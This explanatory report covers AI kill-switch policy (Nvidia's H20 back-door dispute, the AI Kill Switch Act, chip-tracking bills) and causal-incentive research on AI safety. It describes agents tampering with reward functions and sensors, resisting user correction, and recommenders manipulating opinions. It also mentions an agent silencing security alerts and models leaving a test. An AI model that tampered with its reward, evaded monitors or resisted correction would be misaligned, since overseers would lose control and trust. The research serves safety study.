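Sharing control among states creates a further danger. If every state has to approve changes to the rules on the chips, a state that had secretly found a way around those rules could block a repair and remain the only one free of them. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone might make such an agreement unacceptable to important states.

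### Nvidia's H20 and the back-door dispute

A back door is a hidden way into a device. In late July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia and demanded documents about alleged vulnerabilities in its H20 AI chip, according to Particle.news' *Nvidia Rejects Kill Switch and Backdoor Mandates for AI Chips*. The United States had recently lifted export restrictions on the H20, according to Kicevski's (2025) *Nvidia Firmly Denies Any Secret Backdoors or Kill Switches in Its GPUs*.

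The regulator pointed to a US proposal to put tracking functions in exported chips. It published no evidence that the H20 had a back door, but the worry was still reasonable. A buyer may find a back door by testing a chip, but cannot easily show that a chip with tens of billions of transistors has none. The maker's denial is weak evidence if the maker answers to a rival government that is openly discussing such controls.

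Nvidia replied on August 5 with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, written by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) describes him as a former US government cybersecurity official. Reber argued that a built-in control endangers everyone who depends on the chip, because criminals and hostile states will try to take it over. He listed uses of Nvidia's GPUs, including medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems. He also argued that good security relies on several layers of protection, and that a kill switch adds a single point of failure.

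Reber's example was the Clipper Chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while keeping a way to decrypt them. The government planned to split each chip's key between two federal agencies, so neither could use it alone. In 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the encryption and block the government's access. The public did not trust the chip, and the government eventually abandoned it. Splitting a key is therefore not enough to win trust, especially if both holders belong to the same government.

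Reber also objected that a kill switch takes control away from the person who bought the chip. He compared a chip with such a switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Phone owners, by contrast, can choose whether to turn on remote wiping.

Nvidia had a commercial reason to reassure its Chinese customers, but that does not make Reber's argument wrong. Petrie's own list of threats supports part of it, since destroying the signing keys would permanently disable every chip that depends on them.

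### Open designs and their limits

The flexHEG proposals call for controls that buyers know about and can inspect. Aarne and Petrie suggest basing them on open-source security projects such as OpenTitan, which publishes designs for a root of trust. Reviewers from rival countries would examine the design, and its engineers would have to justify each choice. If states still suspected a hidden weakness, they could jointly design the parts from the start.

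Publication alone does not rule out a back door. Aarne and Petrie mention the suspicion that the US National Security Agency weakened Dual_EC_DRBG, a published standard for generating random numbers. Because the standard was public, outside researchers were able to point out the possible back door in 2007, about a year after its release, but the US standards institute did not withdraw it until 2014.

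For countries that cannot work together, Aarne and Petrie describe a device with two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, whose outputs must match. A back door in one processor would not help its maker, because the other processor's output would differ and the device would lock. They suggest this redundancy might raise the cost of the security measures from 5% to 10% of the device's cost. But either bloc could stop the device by building a processor that deliberately gave the wrong output, so the arrangement prevents secret use of the chip better than it prevents sabotage.

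An open design answers the objection to secrecy, provided inspectors also check that the manufactured hardware matches the published design. Shared keys and backups reduce the danger of a single point of failure. Better engineering will not resolve the objection about consent, because a switch that the owner can disable is useless against an owner who defies a stop order. The remaining disagreement is about whether anyone should have the power to shut down an AI against its owner's will.

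### A shutdown by export order

Governments can stop an AI system without special hardware if its developer obeys the law. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

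An order directed at some users therefore stopped the models for all of them. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises a Lawfare article in which Alan Rozenshtein argued that the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal standard for using it. The office of Lieu, the Democratic congressman who wrote the AI Kill Switch Act, said in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the department had "to awkwardly use an export law" and that the government needed clear authority.

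### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the text Lieu published, covers an AI system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

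Read literally, the revenue test would exclude a new model until the year after it had earned that much. The Department of Homeland Security might close this gap when it updates the definitions, which it would have to do within 90 days of the bill becoming law and then every year.

The department would require each covered company to be able to stop the system from producing outputs, end users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut it down. Lieu's office says that the bill also requires an ability to throttle, or slow, the system, but the text only requires the department to consider mandating this. The same applies to several other milder measures, such as moving important operations to a backup or an older version of the system.

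The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. First, the Secretary would have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. The term includes:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage
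- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitor or shutdown mechanism
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

The government would send the company an order rather than hold a key or switch of its own. The company would have to carry out the order, notify users where practicable, and preserve the model's weights and records. Officials would then check compliance through an audit, an inspection or other evidence. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, compared with up to $2 million for other violations. At the higher rate, a company with the minimum revenue of $500 million could owe that amount in 25 days.

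A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Users could therefore lose the system for days because of a mistaken order before anyone outside the department reviewed it. The Secretary would have to report each order to Congress, but the bill would exempt companies' nonpublic submissions from freedom-of-information laws.

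The bill does not require the shutdown capability to resist tampering by the AI system or to run on separate hardware. An AI system that sabotaged its shutdown would cause a covered incident. The company would have to report the incident within 15 days of learning about it, and the Secretary could order a shutdown. But the company might have to carry out that order with the mechanism the system had just sabotaged. The department could address this in its rules, or in the voluntary shutdown standards it would have to publish within 180 days, but the bill does not require it to.

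The bill might not have covered the incident that preceded it either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that covered incidents must occur outside structured testing, but the Hugging Face breach began during a test and involved an unreleased model. A lawyer could reply that the models had left the test by the time they reached Hugging Face's servers, and the bill does not settle which moment counts.

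Klaassen and Frazier argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Lawfare, October 2026) that lawmakers' plans for kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who can order a shutdown, what it covers and when it is justified. The AI Kill Switch Act names the official who gives the order, but it is less clear about what a shutdown covers. It never defines "shut down" or explains what a company must do about copies of a model on other people's computers.

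The third criticism is also persuasive. A loss-of-control scenario includes an AI system changing safety restrictions without permission, so the OpenAI agent that silenced security alerts in October would probably have qualified. The bill requires a proportionate response to such an incident, but the Secretary judges what is proportionate.

At the end of November the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends. House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on November 18, which may help him in the next Congress if the bill does not pass in this one.

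### The EU's stop button and the US chip bills

The European Union's AI Act bases its human-oversight duty on what a system is used for, regardless of what it cost to train. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or running critical infrastructure, so that the people overseeing them can intervene or press a "stop" button that brings the system to a safe halt. Article 15 requires these systems to withstand interference by unauthorised third parties, but neither article expressly requires the button to withstand interference by the AI system itself. The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

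In the United States, the bills closest to becoming law deal with where chips go. The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year to require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for detecting illegal diversion. That could mean inspections, company statements or location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill's "periodic" inspections need not be surprise visits, so owners might have time to move smuggled chips.

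The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them.

On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes his approval as the last one needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. One of the other two chip bills would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

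## How a causal diagram is checked for paths to a protected variable

A causal influence diagram lets an analyst check for a motive an AI agent might have to interfere with a protected variable, such as an off-switch or a reward. The analyst looks for a path of arrows that runs from the agent's decision, through the variable, to whatever the agent is trying to maximise. If there is no such path, the agent cannot advance its goal by influencing the variable.

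Decision analysts have drawn influence diagrams since the 1970s, mainly to help people make better decisions. In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt, Carey and colleagues used a causal version to work out what an AI agent would have reason to influence. Carey extended that work in an Oxford doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024).

### Nodes, arrows and functions

A causal influence diagram has three kinds of node. A decision node, drawn as a rectangle, represents a choice the agent makes. A utility node, drawn as a diamond, represents a quantity the agent tries to maximise. The other nodes represent everything else the analyst considers relevant.

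An arrow from a variable into a decision node is an information link, which means that the agent knows the variable's value when it decides. Any other arrow means that one variable directly affects another. The arrows must not form a loop.

In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who decides each morning whether to water his lawn. The sprinkler is his decision node, and the greenness of the grass is his utility node. The weather affects both the grass and the forecast, and the sprinkler affects the grass. Information links run from the forecast and the newspaper's arrival to the sprinkler, because Jones knows about both when he decides.

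The diagram shows that the sprinkler affects the grass but not by how much. A structural causal influence model adds this detail by giving every variable except the decision a function. The function computes the variable's value from the variables with arrows into it and from its own random input. The decision has no function until the agent adopts a policy, a rule that turns what the agent observes into a choice. A policy is optimal if it gives the highest expected utility.

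Carey has an example with only two functions, in which the agent chooses D to be 0 or 1:

W = D  
U = W + D

Arrows run from D to W, from W to the utility U, and from D directly to U. The optimal choice is D = 1, which gives W = 1 and U = 2.

### The instrumental control incentive

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if its influence on X changes the utility it obtains. Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the test by imagining two copies of the agent's decision. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other affects it in every other way. If changing the first copy would change the agent's utility, the agent has this incentive.

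The formal definition compares two averages. Let o be what the agent observes, and let d be some alternative to its actual decision. Let U′ be the utility the agent would obtain if X took the value it would have had under d, while the agent's actual decision stayed the same. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy,

E[U′ | o] ≠ E[U | o]

where E[ | o] means the average given what the agent observes. In Carey's example, the agent chooses D = 1 and obtains 2. Under the alternative D = 0, W would have been 0. Putting that value into the second function while D stays at 1 gives U′ = 0 + 1 = 1. Since 1 differs from 2, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on W.

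*Agent Incentives* also gives a criterion that requires only the diagram. A diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. "Admits" means that at least one set of functions consistent with the arrows produces the incentive. A directed path is one that follows every arrow forwards. X may itself be the utility node.

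If no path runs through X, there is no incentive, because either the decision cannot reach X or X cannot reach the utility. In the first case, X would have had the same value under d, so nothing changes. In the second, X may change but the utility does not. Either way, U′ equals U whatever the functions are, so the two averages are equal.

Carey proves the converse by building a model for any diagram that has a path. The decision can be 0 or 1, every variable on the path copies the one before it, and everything off the path is 0. The agent chooses 1 and gets a utility of 1. If X took the value it would have had under a decision of 0, the utility would fall to 0. This model matches the diagram's arrows, but it may behave nothing like the system the analyst is studying.

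The criterion works only if the arrows reflect real causes. Carey shows this by replacing the second function with U = 2D, which removes the arrow from W to U. Each choice of D still gives the same W and U as before, so nobody could tell the two models apart just by watching the agent. But in the new model no path to U runs through W, so the agent has no incentive to influence W. To find out which model is right, somebody would have to change W without changing D and see whether U changes.

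### Value of control and response incentives

A variable has positive value of control if being able to set it would let the agent raise its expected utility, whether or not the agent has any means of setting it. Mr Jones would benefit from controlling the weather, but his sprinkler doesn't affect it, so the weather has value of control but no instrumental control incentive.

A response incentive concerns influence in the other direction, from a variable to the agent. A variable has one if every optimal policy changes its decision when that variable changes. For example, Jones sees only the forecast, but he still responds to the weather because the weather affects the forecast.

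An analyst checking for either of these must first delete useless information links. A link is useless if the linked variable adds no information about the utility beyond what the agent's decision and other observations already provide. Jones learns nothing about his grass from whether the newspaper has come, so the analyst deletes that link. Without this step, the path from the newspaper through the sprinkler to the grass would suggest that controlling newspaper deliveries could help the lawn.

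| Concept | Path to look for | Variables with such a path in the lawn diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental control incentive | From the decision through X to a utility node | Grass |
| Value of control | From X to a utility node, after deleting useless links | Weather, forecast, grass |
| Response incentive | From X to the decision, after deleting useless links | Weather, forecast |

Carey also uses the response-incentive criterion to find unfairness. In an invented example, a university's program predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Gender has no effect on grades, so its link to the prediction is useless. Race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the grade. Every optimal program might therefore respond to race without receiving it as an input. Taking away the program's access to the school removes the path.

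For an off-switch, designers want the agent to respond to the shutdown command but to have no incentive to influence whether anybody gives it.

### Auditing a content recommender

The main safety example in *Agent Incentives* is a system that chooses posts for a user and tries to get as many clicks as possible. Its designers want it to suit the user's interests, but not to change the user's opinions in order to get more clicks. The diagram has five nodes:

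- original user opinions, which the user holds before seeing the posts
- model of original opinions, the system's estimate of them
- posts to show, the decision
- influenced user opinions, which the user holds after seeing the posts
- clicks, the utility.

Original opinions affect both the model and the influenced opinions. An information link runs from the model to the decision. The posts affect clicks both directly and through the influenced opinions.

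The protected variable is influenced user opinions. An analyst follows the arrows forwards from the decision, the posts, and finds two paths to the utility, clicks. One path is direct. The other passes through influenced user opinions, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on them. No path leads from the posts to the original opinions or to the model, so the system cannot have such an incentive on either.

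Carey suggests that one reason the system might use the path through opinions is that an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict. For example, suppose the user starts out calm, balanced posts leave the user calm, and inflammatory posts make the user angry.

| Posts shown | Clicks from a user who stays calm | Clicks after the posts have had their effect |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 6 | 6 |
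| Inflammatory | 4 | 10 |

A system that maximises clicks shows the inflammatory posts and gets 10 clicks. If the user had stayed calm, the same posts would have got 4. The other 6 come entirely from changing the user's opinions.

Carey's solution is to have the system maximise hypothetical clicks instead of real ones. Hypothetical clicks are those the user would have given these posts if the user had previously seen only inert posts, which change nobody's opinions. The new diagram replaces clicks with hypothetical clicks as the utility node. It also adds a node for the inert posts and one for the counterfactual opinions the user would hold after seeing them. Arrows run to hypothetical clicks from the posts and from the counterfactual opinions.

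When the analyst checks the diagram again, an arrow still runs from the posts to influenced user opinions, but no arrow leads from there to the utility. The diagram therefore no longer admits an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions. The system can still raise its score by choosing posts that the user would like anyway. With the numbers above, inflammatory posts now score 4 and balanced posts score 6, so the system shows the balanced ones.

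Nobody can count hypothetical clicks, because they never happen. Carey cites Carroll and colleagues (2022), who found assumptions under which developers could estimate them from gradual shifts in a user's behaviour. If the estimate relied on opinions that the system had already changed, the diagram would again have an arrow from influenced opinions to the utility, and the path would return. Carey also reports that Farquhar and colleagues (2022) tried an objective of this type on a simplified recommender and found that the recommender changed users' preferences more slowly.

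An analyst can check a five-node diagram by eye. For larger diagrams, the analyst can use PyCID, an open-source Python library. Everitt, Carey and colleagues write in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* that it can apply the graphical criteria. If the user also supplies the functions, PyCID can compute optimal policies and test whether an incentive is present. It checks only the diagram it is given, so it cannot find an arrow that the analyst forgot to draw.

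### Side effects

An agent can change a variable without an incentive to do so. Suppose a calm user would click inflammatory posts 7 times instead of 4. If the recommender were scored on hypothetical clicks, it would now choose those posts, because they would score 7 and the alternative 6. The posts would still make the user angry, even though the recommender would gain nothing from that anger.

Armstrong and Gorman raised this problem in *Counterfactual control incentives*. The criterion's developers agreed that a variable without a control incentive is not necessarily safe from the agent. They originally used the name "control incentive", and added "instrumental" to make clear that it covers influence as a means to utility, not side effects.

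Carey's thesis adds a separate concept for side effects, the impact incentive. The analyst first chooses a baseline policy, such as showing inert posts, and a way to measure how far a variable moves. A variable has an impact incentive if every optimal policy moves it more than a set distance from its value under the baseline.

The criterion for an impact incentive is easier to meet, because the decision must reach both the protected variable and a utility node but can do so along separate paths. The redesigned recommender meets it, since arrows run from the posts to both influenced opinions and hypothetical clicks. Removing the instrumental control incentive therefore does not guarantee that the system will leave opinions unchanged.

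Designers could instead penalise the system whenever the user's opinions move away from the baseline. This penalty, called an impact measure, depends on influenced opinions, so it creates a new path from the posts through those opinions to the utility. The system then has an incentive to control the user's opinions to keep them where they were. For example, it might suppress posts from political extremists that would otherwise change the user's mind.

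Whether that is desirable depends on what the designers want to protect. Carey recommends an impact measure if the designers know how the variable should behave and want to prevent any drift. An objective like hypothetical clicks is better if people should remain free to change their minds but the system should not try to change them. The path criterion cannot make this distinction because it treats incentives to preserve a variable and to manipulate it the same way.

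### What the criterion cannot settle

The absence of a path rules out an instrumental control incentive for every set of functions that fits the diagram, but the presence of one shows only that an incentive is possible. For example, if anger made the number of clicks more variable but left the average unchanged, there would still be a path through the user's opinions, but the system would gain nothing by using it. Carey notes that nobody has established how often an incentive is present when the diagram allows one. He thinks it may be possible to prove that one is nearly always present, because a similar result holds for statistical dependence between variables.

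The criteria also don't measure how strong an incentive is. They don't distinguish a path that could earn the recommender one extra click a year from one that could double its clicks. To tell them apart, an analyst needs to know how strongly each variable affects the next. The strength of an instrumental control incentive is especially hard to measure, because the definition combines one decision with the effects of another, and no experiment can observe both at once.

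The check also requires knowledge of the causal relations. Carey argues that this is often realistic for an agent's designers, since many of the arrows follow from their own choices about its inputs and objective. If they know too little about the agent's surroundings, they cannot draw the diagram. They might not need the criteria if they have plenty of experimental data, because they could measure the behaviour that worries them directly.

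Some situations do not fit a fixed diagram because the variables and their relations depend on what happened earlier. For example, if an agent can start copies of itself, a copy's decisions exist only if the agent has made that copy. A tree of possible events can represent such situations, but Carey leaves developing criteria for these trees to future work.

The definitions describe optimal policies, which real training may not find. Everitt, Fox and colleagues list computing limits and the choice of learning algorithm among the other factors that shape an agent's behaviour.

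### Several decisions

The main theorems cover a single decision, but most agents make many. Carey illustrates the difficulty with a combination lock whose code is 9, 9. The agent sets one dial and then the other, and gets a utility of 1 if the lock opens. It has an instrumental control incentive on the second dial if it set the first to 9, but not if it set the first to 8, because the lock will then stay shut whatever it does next.

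An incentive at one decision can depend on the agent's policy at the others. Carey proves that an analyst can still rule out an incentive by treating every other decision as an ordinary node and applying the single-decision criterion. If no path runs through the protected variable, the incentive is absent at that decision, whatever policy the agent follows at the others.

Everitt, Fox and colleagues also mention the option of treating the agent's whole policy as a single decision. The original theorems then apply, but the analyst can no longer say which action has the incentive.

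*MONA* (2025) applies the path criterion to each action in a longer task. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for rewards that arrive many steps later, so its diagram allows an incentive to influence every later state and reward. MONA trains each action only on its immediate reward and an overseer's approval, so the paths run only through the state that the action produces, the immediate reward and the approval. The agent has no reason to set up a situation that will lead to reward several steps later unless the overseer approves of the action that begins it. But the approval is still on a path, so the agent may have an incentive to influence the approval.

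What an agent remembers between decisions affects which information links are useless, and therefore the criteria for value of control and response incentives. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) settles when knowing a variable could help an agent that forgets only what it no longer needs. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (2024) answers the same question for some diagrams where the agent may also forget something useful, but the question is still partly open for such diagrams.

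*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) extends the underlying models to decisions that recur indefinitely. The extended models can represent both what an agent remembers and how it forms those memories. So far they cover only one agent.

### Several agents

The criterion is less reliable when other agents can adapt. An opponent who learns that an agent has better information may act more cautiously, so the extra information can leave the agent worse off. If one agent observes another's policy and responds to it, the policies influence each other through a path missing from the original diagram. Carey warns that this could create incentives that the single-agent criterion would rule out.

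The single-agent criterion can miss an incentive in an actor-critic system, a common type of learning system with two parts. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks an action with a high predicted reward. If an analyst treats them as two agents, the actor's utility is the critic's prediction, and the critic's utility is the accuracy of that prediction. The actor's choice changes the state of the world, but the prediction does not depend on the state that follows. Under the criterion, neither part has an incentive to influence the state.

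Yet the actor behaves as if it were trying to control the state, because the critic has learned which actions lead to reward. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) treats the actor and critic as one agent whose utility is the reward, and proves that the resulting simpler diagram is a valid summary of the detailed one. In the simpler diagram, a path runs from the action through the state to the reward, so it shows the incentive to control the state that is missing from the detailed diagram.

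The same problem can arise inside a single program. Q-learning, a widely used method, estimates the reward each action will lead to and picks the action with the highest estimate. Carey draws it in two ways. If the whole program is the agent and reward is its utility, the next state lies on a path from the action to the utility. If the agent is only the part that picks the highest estimate, that estimate is its utility and the next state is a side effect. The program does the same thing in both cases, so an analyst who used only the second diagram could wrongly conclude that the program had no incentive to influence the next state.

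## Keeping the reward channel out of the agent's objective

If a causal diagram shows a path from an agent's actions through its reward channel, designers can try to remove the path by changing what the agent maximises. In 2021 Everitt and colleagues analysed several such changes, stated the assumptions behind each, and illustrated them all in a gridworld of rocks and diamonds.

### Two kinds of tampering in one gridworld

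The agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its user wants diamonds there and no rocks. At each step, the implemented reward function computes the reward as

d × (diamonds in the goal area) + r × (rocks in the goal area)

The user intends d = 1 and r = −1, but the program starts with d = −1 and r = 1, so it rewards rocks. Two cells of the grid hold these numbers, and stepping on either one flips the sign of its number. If the agent walks over the user's cell, the user sets both numbers correctly.

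An ordinary reinforcement learner changes d to 1, leaves r at 1, and collects both rocks and diamonds. With one of each in the goal area, it observes a reward of 2 per step, while the intended function would give 1 − 1 = 0. This is reward function tampering, and the diagram shows it as a path:

action → next reward function → next reward

The designers wanted the agent to use a different path, which runs from its action through the state of the world to the reward. An ordinary agent uses whichever path yields more reward.

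Everitt and colleagues point out that somebody has to specify which cells count as the reward function and what the agent may do near them, because the grid itself doesn't determine what counts as tampering. Here, the agent must not step on the two parameter cells or walk around the user.

In another version of the grid, the reward function is correct but sees only four cells near the agent. The agent can add fake diamonds to this view, as if it had taped small pictures to a camera lens, and the pictures stay there as it moves. The best strategy for an ordinary agent is to fill the view with fake diamonds and go to the goal area, where the function counts diamonds that don't exist. This is input tampering, and its path runs through the sensors:

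action → how the sensors show the world → observation → reward

If the agent and the reward function rely on the same camera, covering the lens also makes it harder for the agent to find its way, which gives it some reason to keep the view clear. Giving them separate sensors removes this reason.

### Scoring the future by the current reward function

When an ordinary agent chooses an action at step k, it tries to maximise

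R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₘ)

Here S is the state of the world at each step, Θ is the reward function in force at that step, and m is the last step. The agent can therefore raise the total by changing a later Θ. In current-reward-function optimisation, the agent scores every future state with the function it has now:

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₖ)

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this for programs that can rewrite their own code. The sum no longer includes later reward functions, and the agent cannot change Θₖ because that function was already in place when the agent chose.

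But a longer path can remain, because after a correction the agent will choose actions that suit the corrected function, and those actions may score lower under the current one. An agent that plans for this has an incentive to prevent the correction. In the gridworld, such an agent avoids both the user and the parameter cells, keeps the wrong function and gathers rocks.

Designers can remove this longer path too by having the agent choose each action as if the current function would also guide all its later actions. This agent ignores how corrections would change its future behaviour. In the gridworld, the user stands on the agent's direct route, and the agent has no reason to walk around them. The user corrects the function, and the agent gathers diamonds from then on.

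That result depends partly on the layout. An agent that ignores corrections has no more reason to seek out the user than to avoid them, so if the user stood in a distant corner, the agent would just gather rocks. It may also waste effort, for example by pushing rocks into the goal area and removing them after a correction.

Everitt and colleagues need up to three assumptions for these results:

- The reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could read it, the agent might change it to persuade them that it would cooperate.
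- The reward function is state-based, meaning that it scores the state of the world and not which reward function is in force.
- The reward function is uninformative, meaning that it tells the agent nothing about how the world will change. Otherwise the agent might alter it to learn something from the user's reaction.

Under all three assumptions, the agent that plans for corrections can have only one instrumental goal concerning its reward function, which is to preserve it. The agent that ignores corrections has no instrumental goals concerning its reward function, and this result needs only the first two assumptions. However, this agent doesn't protect its reward function from accidental damage any more than from legitimate correction. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two agents depends on whether protecting the function from accidents matters more than letting the user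 change it.

### Learning processes the agent cannot influence

An agent can also plan for corrections without resisting them if nothing it does changes what it expects to learn about its goal. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to build such an "uninfluenceable" learning process.

In direct learning, the agent tries to maximise the intended reward, which it does not know, and treats the user's behaviour as evidence of what that reward is. The robot in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' off-switch game is similarly uncertain about its goal. In the gridworld, a direct learner goes to the user as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds. If the grid also contained an unreliable source of corrections, the agent would ignore it.

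A counterfactual learner instead predicts what its reward function would have become if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, such as walking to the user and staying there. Once it has learned how the user makes corrections, it can predict that the user would have chosen diamonds, so it gathers them.

| Agent | Reward it maximises | What it does in the gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | From whichever function is in force at each step | Rewrites the parameters and collects rocks and diamonds |
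| Current function, planning for corrections | From its current function | Avoids the user and gathers rocks |
| Current function, ignoring corrections | From its current function, as if that function would always guide it | Accepts correction and gathers diamonds |
| Direct learner | From the intended function, which it has to infer | Goes to the user, then gathers diamonds |
| Counterfactual learner | From the function a safe policy would have led to | Predicts the correction and gathers diamonds |

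Uninfluenceable learning can make an agent more careful by letting it plan for several possible goals at once, but it can require a lot of computing. Direct learning also requires the designers to specify in advance how a user's behaviour relates to what the user wants, because the intended reward never appears in the agent's data. They might assume that users act more or less rationally, but this would poorly describe data that the agent had corrupted. If the assumption is wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative.

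A counterfactual learner can estimate users' responses from experience if they follow stable rules. But it may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy.

Both kinds of learner may also have an incentive to learn more about what the user wants. This is usually welcome, but Everitt and colleagues note that an agent could do it by forcefully interrogating the user. As a safeguard, they suggest making the agent ignore changes to the learning process. The agent would then have no reason to resist if the user replaced a process that caused trouble.

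### Rewarding beliefs instead of observations

These methods do not prevent the trick with fake diamonds, because in that case the reward function is already correct. One answer is a reward function that depends on everything the agent has done and rewards only an approved sequence of actions. In the gridworld, that sequence is one step up, one step right, then stop. But designers who know the right sequence could program it directly.

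A more useful answer, which Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012, is to base the agent's reward on its beliefs about the world instead of its sensor readings. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) compares the two approaches using the experience machine, an imaginary device from philosophy that gives its user any experience they want. An agent that maximises a reward signal would enter the machine, while one that values the actual state of the world would not.

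An agent can plan with a model that predicts what it will observe next. The reward function scores the model's belief state, which is a summary of everything relevant the agent has seen. Because the agent in the gridworld can later clear the fake diamonds from its view, keeping track of the real diamonds helps the model predict observations, and covering the lens doesn't change how many real diamonds the agent believes are in the goal area.

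This works only if the reward function decodes the belief state correctly. Suppose a model represents 90% confidence that a diamond is in place as (0.9, 0.1). If further training led it to represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9), an unchanged reward function would reward the opposite behaviour. An agent that plans for such changes may have an incentive to stop its model from being retrained, but an agent that ignores them has no such incentive as long as the reward function stays fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

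Belief-based rewards also need observations that sometimes reveal the truth. If the agent could never see anything that distinguishes real diamonds from fake ones, training on prediction would not favor a model that represents the difference.

### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, present a method that covers several of these designs. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberately manipulating it could easily do harm. A person's political views are one example. The reward function's program is another, since a function that the agent has altered might no longer penalise the alteration.

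Let Z be the delicate part, a the action under consideration, ā a default action, and π the policy the agent expects to follow afterwards. The path-specific objective scores a as

U(a, π, Z_ā)

This is the utility the agent would get if it took action a and then followed π, while Z behaved as it would have after ā. Z's value here does not depend on a, so no path runs from the action through Z to the utility. If Z is the reward function and the designers hold it at its current setting, the result is current-reward-function optimisation.

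In a small example, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 and a short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. If the designers treat the person's position as delicate and hold it at "on the path", pushing gains the agent nothing, so it takes the long path. But if the person falls in for some other reason, the agent uses the short path, because it responds to the world as it is.

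Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on simulated recommender systems, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Users became more active when they clicked on recommendations, and more interested in whatever they saw. The training process regularly replaced the least successful recommenders with copies of the most successful, which favoured systems that made users more predictable.

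The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate and estimated in three ways how those preferences would have developed otherwise. They held the preferences at their starting values, simulated the effect of random recommendations, or assumed that each user's preference for their favourite topic slowly grew stronger. Over 100 runs, all three estimates slowed the change in preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time.

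Preferences still changed, because users grew more interested in anything they saw, so even random recommendations had some effect. A path-specific objective removes the incentive to manipulate Z, but it keeps Z safe only if Z is stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable system to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but survives clumsy handling. One example can show that a system is unstable, but proving stability is an open problem. They think it may be reasonable to assume that a reward function's program is stable, because engineers can isolate it.

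Experiments also generally cannot measure the objective once effects extend beyond one step, which is an identification problem. Suppose an action changes an ordinary variable S, which affects the utility both directly and through Z. To compute the objective, the designers need the value S takes after action a for the direct path and the value it takes after ā for the path through Z, but no single run of the world can produce both.

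A simulator can, but otherwise designers have to make further assumptions or use rough estimates. Even a poor estimate of Z removes the incentive if the estimate does not depend on the agent's action, though it may lead the agent to choose badly.

### REALab: a reward stored in movable blocks

Early experiments with neural networks put the reward channel inside the agent's world. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built a simulated 3D environment where agents collect apples and their only feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks. The agents can push or carry these blocks. Moving one distorts a single reading, while moving the other distorts every reading that follows.

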